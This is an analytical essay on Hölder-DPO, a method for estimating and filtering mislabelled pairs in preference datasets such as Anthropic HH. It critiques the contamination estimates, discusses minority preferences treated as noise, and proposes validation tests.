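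The exact integral also requires the true probabilities, which we may not be able to infer from the recorded labels alone. If 26 per cent of the labels on a comparison go against the majority, the cause could be 10 per cent honest dissent and a flip rate of 20 per cent, or 26 per cent honest dissent and no flips. A flexible policy trained with a proper loss would fit a probability of 0.74 in either case, and the exact formula would give an ε̂ of zero. Kanamori and Fujisawa's examples avoid this problem because no single bell curve fits both a cluster around zero and scattered points around 10, whereas a model of a yes/no label can fit any split.

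A language model can detect wrong labels better when the comparisons have more in common. If it has learned from thousands of factual questions that people prefer accurate answers, a label favouring an inaccurate one stands out even when the prompt appears only once. But the model also learns what most annotators prefer on questions of taste or values, so a label that reflects a minority preference stands out in the same way.

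Fujisawa and colleagues treat minority opinions as noise, which they call a utilitarian view of robustness. For uses such as deliberative dialogue, they recommend methods designed to protect underrepresented groups, and they cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet every reasonable requirement. Their reasoning applies to the estimate ε̂ as well as to the loss, because ε̂ counts deviation from what the policy has learned, and calling all of that deviation mislabelling assumes that the majority is right.

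### Tests with known flips

On the film reviews, where the researchers flipped the labels themselves, ε̂ was accurate up to a contamination ratio of 0.2 and then began to level off. At a true ratio of 0.4, it was only 0.24 with the default γ = 2. Fujisawa and colleagues explain that the estimate depends on the trained policy, which gets slightly worse as noise increases, but they say it still reliably ranks datasets by noise level.

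The ranking would be most useful for datasets that differ a lot in noise. If ε̂ rises only from about 0.20 to 0.24 while the true ratio doubles, an estimate of 0.24 could correspond to almost any true ratio between the original and doubled values, and ordinary variation between training runs could reverse the order of two datasets.

Part of the levelling off may come from margins that are still too small. Suppose 40 per cent of labels are flipped, every correct label has the same positive margin, and every flipped label has a negative margin of the same size. The policy then separates correct from flipped labels perfectly, however small the margins are. But at γ = 2, ε̂ is 0.21 when the margins are 1 in size, 0.34 at 2, 0.38 at 3 and 0.40 at 5. The estimate therefore depends on how long training lasts and how quickly the margins grow.

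The researchers also varied γ at a contamination ratio of 0.4. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were flipped. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the reported estimates and precision.

| γ | Average reward | ε̂ | Precision | Flips found | Wrong labels left after removing flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8975 | 0.2503 | 0.6433 | 40% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.9420 | 0.2373 | 0.9286 | 55% | 24% |
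| 4 | 0.9446 | 0.3083 | 0.8902 | 69% | 18% |
| 6 | 0.9561 | 0.4123 | 0.8328 | 86% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.9470 | 0.4380 | 0.7860 | 86% | 10% |

Flagging pairs at random would give a precision of 0.4, so the ranking does better than chance at every γ. At γ = 2, about 93 per cent of the flagged pairs are flips, even though the method never sees a trusted label. But the algorithm flags only about 2,370 of the 10,000 pairs and misses around 1,800 of the 4,000 flips. If a developer removed the flagged pairs, nearly a quarter of the remaining labels would still be wrong.

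According to Fujisawa and colleagues, a higher γ improves the estimated ratio but lowers precision. Higher values look better for cleaning a dataset this noisy. At γ = 6, the algorithm finds 86 per cent of the flips, although it discards about 690 correct pairs instead of 170. The default is more attractive when correct pairs are scarce or expensive.

The table does not establish that γ = 6 gives accurate estimates in general. For fixed scores, ε̂ can only rise with γ, so some of the increase from 0.24 to 0.44 may come from the formula rather than better detection. The estimate happens to be close to the true value at γ = 6 and is already too high at γ = 8. On a dataset with 20 per cent flips, where the default was accurate, γ = 6 might overestimate. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that matching γ to the true ratio would work best and that this ratio is usually unknown.

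ε̂ doesn't measure how good the list is. It is about a quarter at both γ = 1 and γ = 2, but the list's precision is 0.64 at γ = 1 and 0.93 at γ = 2. A developer without the true labels couldn't tell from ε̂ that the list at γ = 1 was much worse.

On Golden HH, the dialogue dataset with many responses from GPT-4, both the estimated ratio and the precision were nearly perfect for contamination ratios from 0 to 0.4. Results were similar for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, so they don't depend on one base model. The policy may be able to recognise GPT-4's style, which would make flipped labels easy to spot. The fitted probabilities would then be close to 0 or 1, which is when the corrected formula is accurate. So the levelling off on film reviews doesn't happen on every dataset, but Golden HH is probably much easier than most human preference data.

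### Could DPO do the same?

A policy trained with any of these losses has a fitted probability for every pair, so one can sort the pairs and put the scores into the same formula as with Hölder-DPO. Fujisawa and colleagues describe the ability to estimate how many labels are wrong, and which ones, as unique to Hölder-DPO. They cite their theorem that the rival losses don't redescend, but that theorem is about the influence of extreme flips on the parameters and doesn't cover how well a policy ranks pairs.

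The estimated ratio would probably be less accurate under DPO. If annotators are unanimous and 40 per cent of the labels are flipped, DPO ideally fits a probability of 0.6 to the correct labels and 0.4 to the flipped ones. The corrected formula at γ = 2 then gives an ε̂ of only 0.06. Hölder-DPO at γ = 2 pushes these probabilities towards 1 and 0, and at those limits the formula gives the correct value of 0.40. This advantage comes from exaggerating preferences, which also makes the method count sincere minority preferences as mistakes.

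DPO would still rank the pairs perfectly in this example, so a developer with an estimate of the flip rate from another source could flag the lowest 40 per cent and find every flip. In real training, DPO may memorise more of the wrong labels and so raise their scores, which would make the ranking less accurate. Measuring how much Hölder-DPO improves the ranking itself would require flagging the same number of pairs with each loss and comparing the precision.

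### Is a quarter of Anthropic HH mislabelled?

Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to the original Anthropic HH dataset, whose true contamination ratio is unknown. Training Phi-2 on it gave an ε̂ of about 0.25, the highest estimate among three datasets without added flips. They note that this agrees with earlier reports of more than 25 per cent inconsistent feedback.

The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because inconsistent feedback includes honest disagreement, which the estimate also counts. If annotators made no mistakes but split 75 to 25 on every comparison, ideal training at γ = 2 would still give an ε̂ of exactly 0.25. The true share of mislabelled pairs could also be higher than 0.25, since the method gave a similar figure on film reviews when 40 per cent of the labels were wrong.

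Fujisawa and colleagues inspected some of the pairs that the algorithm flagged and found that the prompts were often requests a chatbot should refuse, yet both responses provided information. The earlier examples about cocaine and hidden cameras are two such pairs. The researchers judged the labels in those two examples by helpfulness alone, although they describe the task as producing responses that are more helpful and less harmful. The recorded labels are reasonable if harmlessness also counts, so the examples could equally show the algorithm removing labels that discourage harmful answers.

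The algorithm could easily treat a deliberate label as a wrong one. If most comparisons in the dataset reward helpful detail, the policy learns to prefer detail, and labels that reward caution become improbable. The algorithm can't distinguish labeling errors from deliberate exceptions to the general rule.

### Does removing the flagged pairs help?

The most practical evidence comes from retraining. Fujisawa and colleagues removed the flagged pairs from Anthropic HH, trained a model with each loss on the remaining data, and compared win rates before and after the removal. Every method improved. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data also beat Hölder-DPO trained on the raw data. The researchers expected this, reasoning that simpler losses work better once the noise is gone, and they suggest using Hölder-DPO both as a filter before training and as a loss.

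This would be useful to developers even if the estimated ratio were wrong. They could keep their existing DPO code and run Hölder-DPO once to choose the data, although they would have to train two models instead of one. The result also suggests that removing improbable labels and starting again performs somewhat better than gradually discounting them during training, possibly because discounting leaves every flipped pair at full weight early in training.

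A higher win rate after filtering doesn't show that the removed labels were wrong. Suppose annotators honestly split 75 to 25 on a kind of comparison. DPO's ideal margin is log 3, or 1.10, and with β = 0.1 the policy shifts the odds between the two responses by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. If the filter removes half of the minority labels, the split becomes 86 to 14 and the ideal margin rises to log 6. The factor grows to about 60 million, which moves the policy much further towards the majority's preference. A judge that shares this preference would record a higher win rate, even though the filter removed only honest opinions.

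Two controls would help separate these explanations. One is to train DPO on the raw data with a lower β, which also allows a larger shift. If that gives the same win rate, the filter may have done little more than loosen the limit on how far the policy moves. The other is to remove the same number of pairs at random, to check whether the improvement comes from a change in dataset size or the number of training steps.

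### What would validate the estimate?

The most direct test would be to have new annotators relabel random samples of flagged and unflagged pairs from Anthropic HH, using the original instructions but without seeing the original labels. The instructions need to be the same because an annotator choosing the more helpful answer and one choosing the less harmful answer could disagree and both be right.

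Ten new opinions per pair would be enough to distinguish most plain errors from close calls, but one would not. If 60 per cent of people prefer the first response and the recorded label favours the second, a single new annotator will contradict that label 60 per cent of the time, although nobody has made a mistake. With ten new annotators, the chance that at least nine contradict it is under 5 per cent. If the label is a plain error on a comparison where 99 per cent of people agree, that chance is over 99 per cent. A sample of 400 flagged pairs would be enough to estimate the share of errors to within about five percentage points.

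The unflagged sample is needed to find mistakes that the algorithm missed. For example, if 40 per cent of the flagged quarter turned out to be errors, along with 5 per cent of the rest, the true contamination ratio would be

0.25 · 0.40 + 0.75 · 0.05 = 0.14.

In that case the algorithm would still be a useful filter, since flagged pairs would be eight times as likely to be mislabeled as the others. But most of the pairs it removed would be correctly labeled or ambiguous, and the reported share of wrong labels would be nearly twice the true share.

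A cheaper test is to flip more labels at random in the raw dataset and see how far ε̂ rises. If 25 per cent of the labels are already wrong, flipping a random 10 per cent of the dataset should raise the share of wrong labels to 30 per cent rather than 35, because some of the new flips correct old mistakes. If only 5 per cent are wrong, the share should rise to 14 per cent. Comparing ε̂ with these figures would show whether the estimate levels off on Anthropic HH as it does on film reviews. The test can't distinguish mistakes from honest minority opinions, though, because flipping a minority label turns it into the majority one, just as flipping a mistaken label corrects it.

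The estimate should also stay about the same for the same dataset. On film reviews it ranged from 0.24 to 0.44 depending on γ, although the share of wrong labels didn't change. Repeating the Anthropic HH analysis with other values of γ, base models and training lengths would show how much of the 0.25 comes from those choices. A policy that has memorised a wrong label gives it a high score, so it would also help to score pairs that the policy hasn't trained on, for instance by training on half the data and scoring the other half.

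In the later paper, Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara address the lack of an error range with a method called Hölder–Bayes, which considers many plausible combinations of model parameters and contamination ratio instead of a single best fit. For each combination, it flags the number of observations implied by the contamination ratio, and an observation's final score is how often it is flagged. A pair flagged 95 per cent of the time is a better candidate for removal than one flagged 55 per cent of the time. In their experiments they calculate the integral exactly, so they don't need the correction used in Hölder-DPO. Exploring the parameters of a whole language model this way would take a lot of computation, but training with several random seeds and counting how often each pair is flagged would be a rough substitute.

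Developers who filter safety data should test the resulting model on harmful requests, separately from its overall win rate. If the filter removes many labels that favour the less informative answer to such requests, the model could become more willing to help with them even as its win rate on general helpfulness rises.
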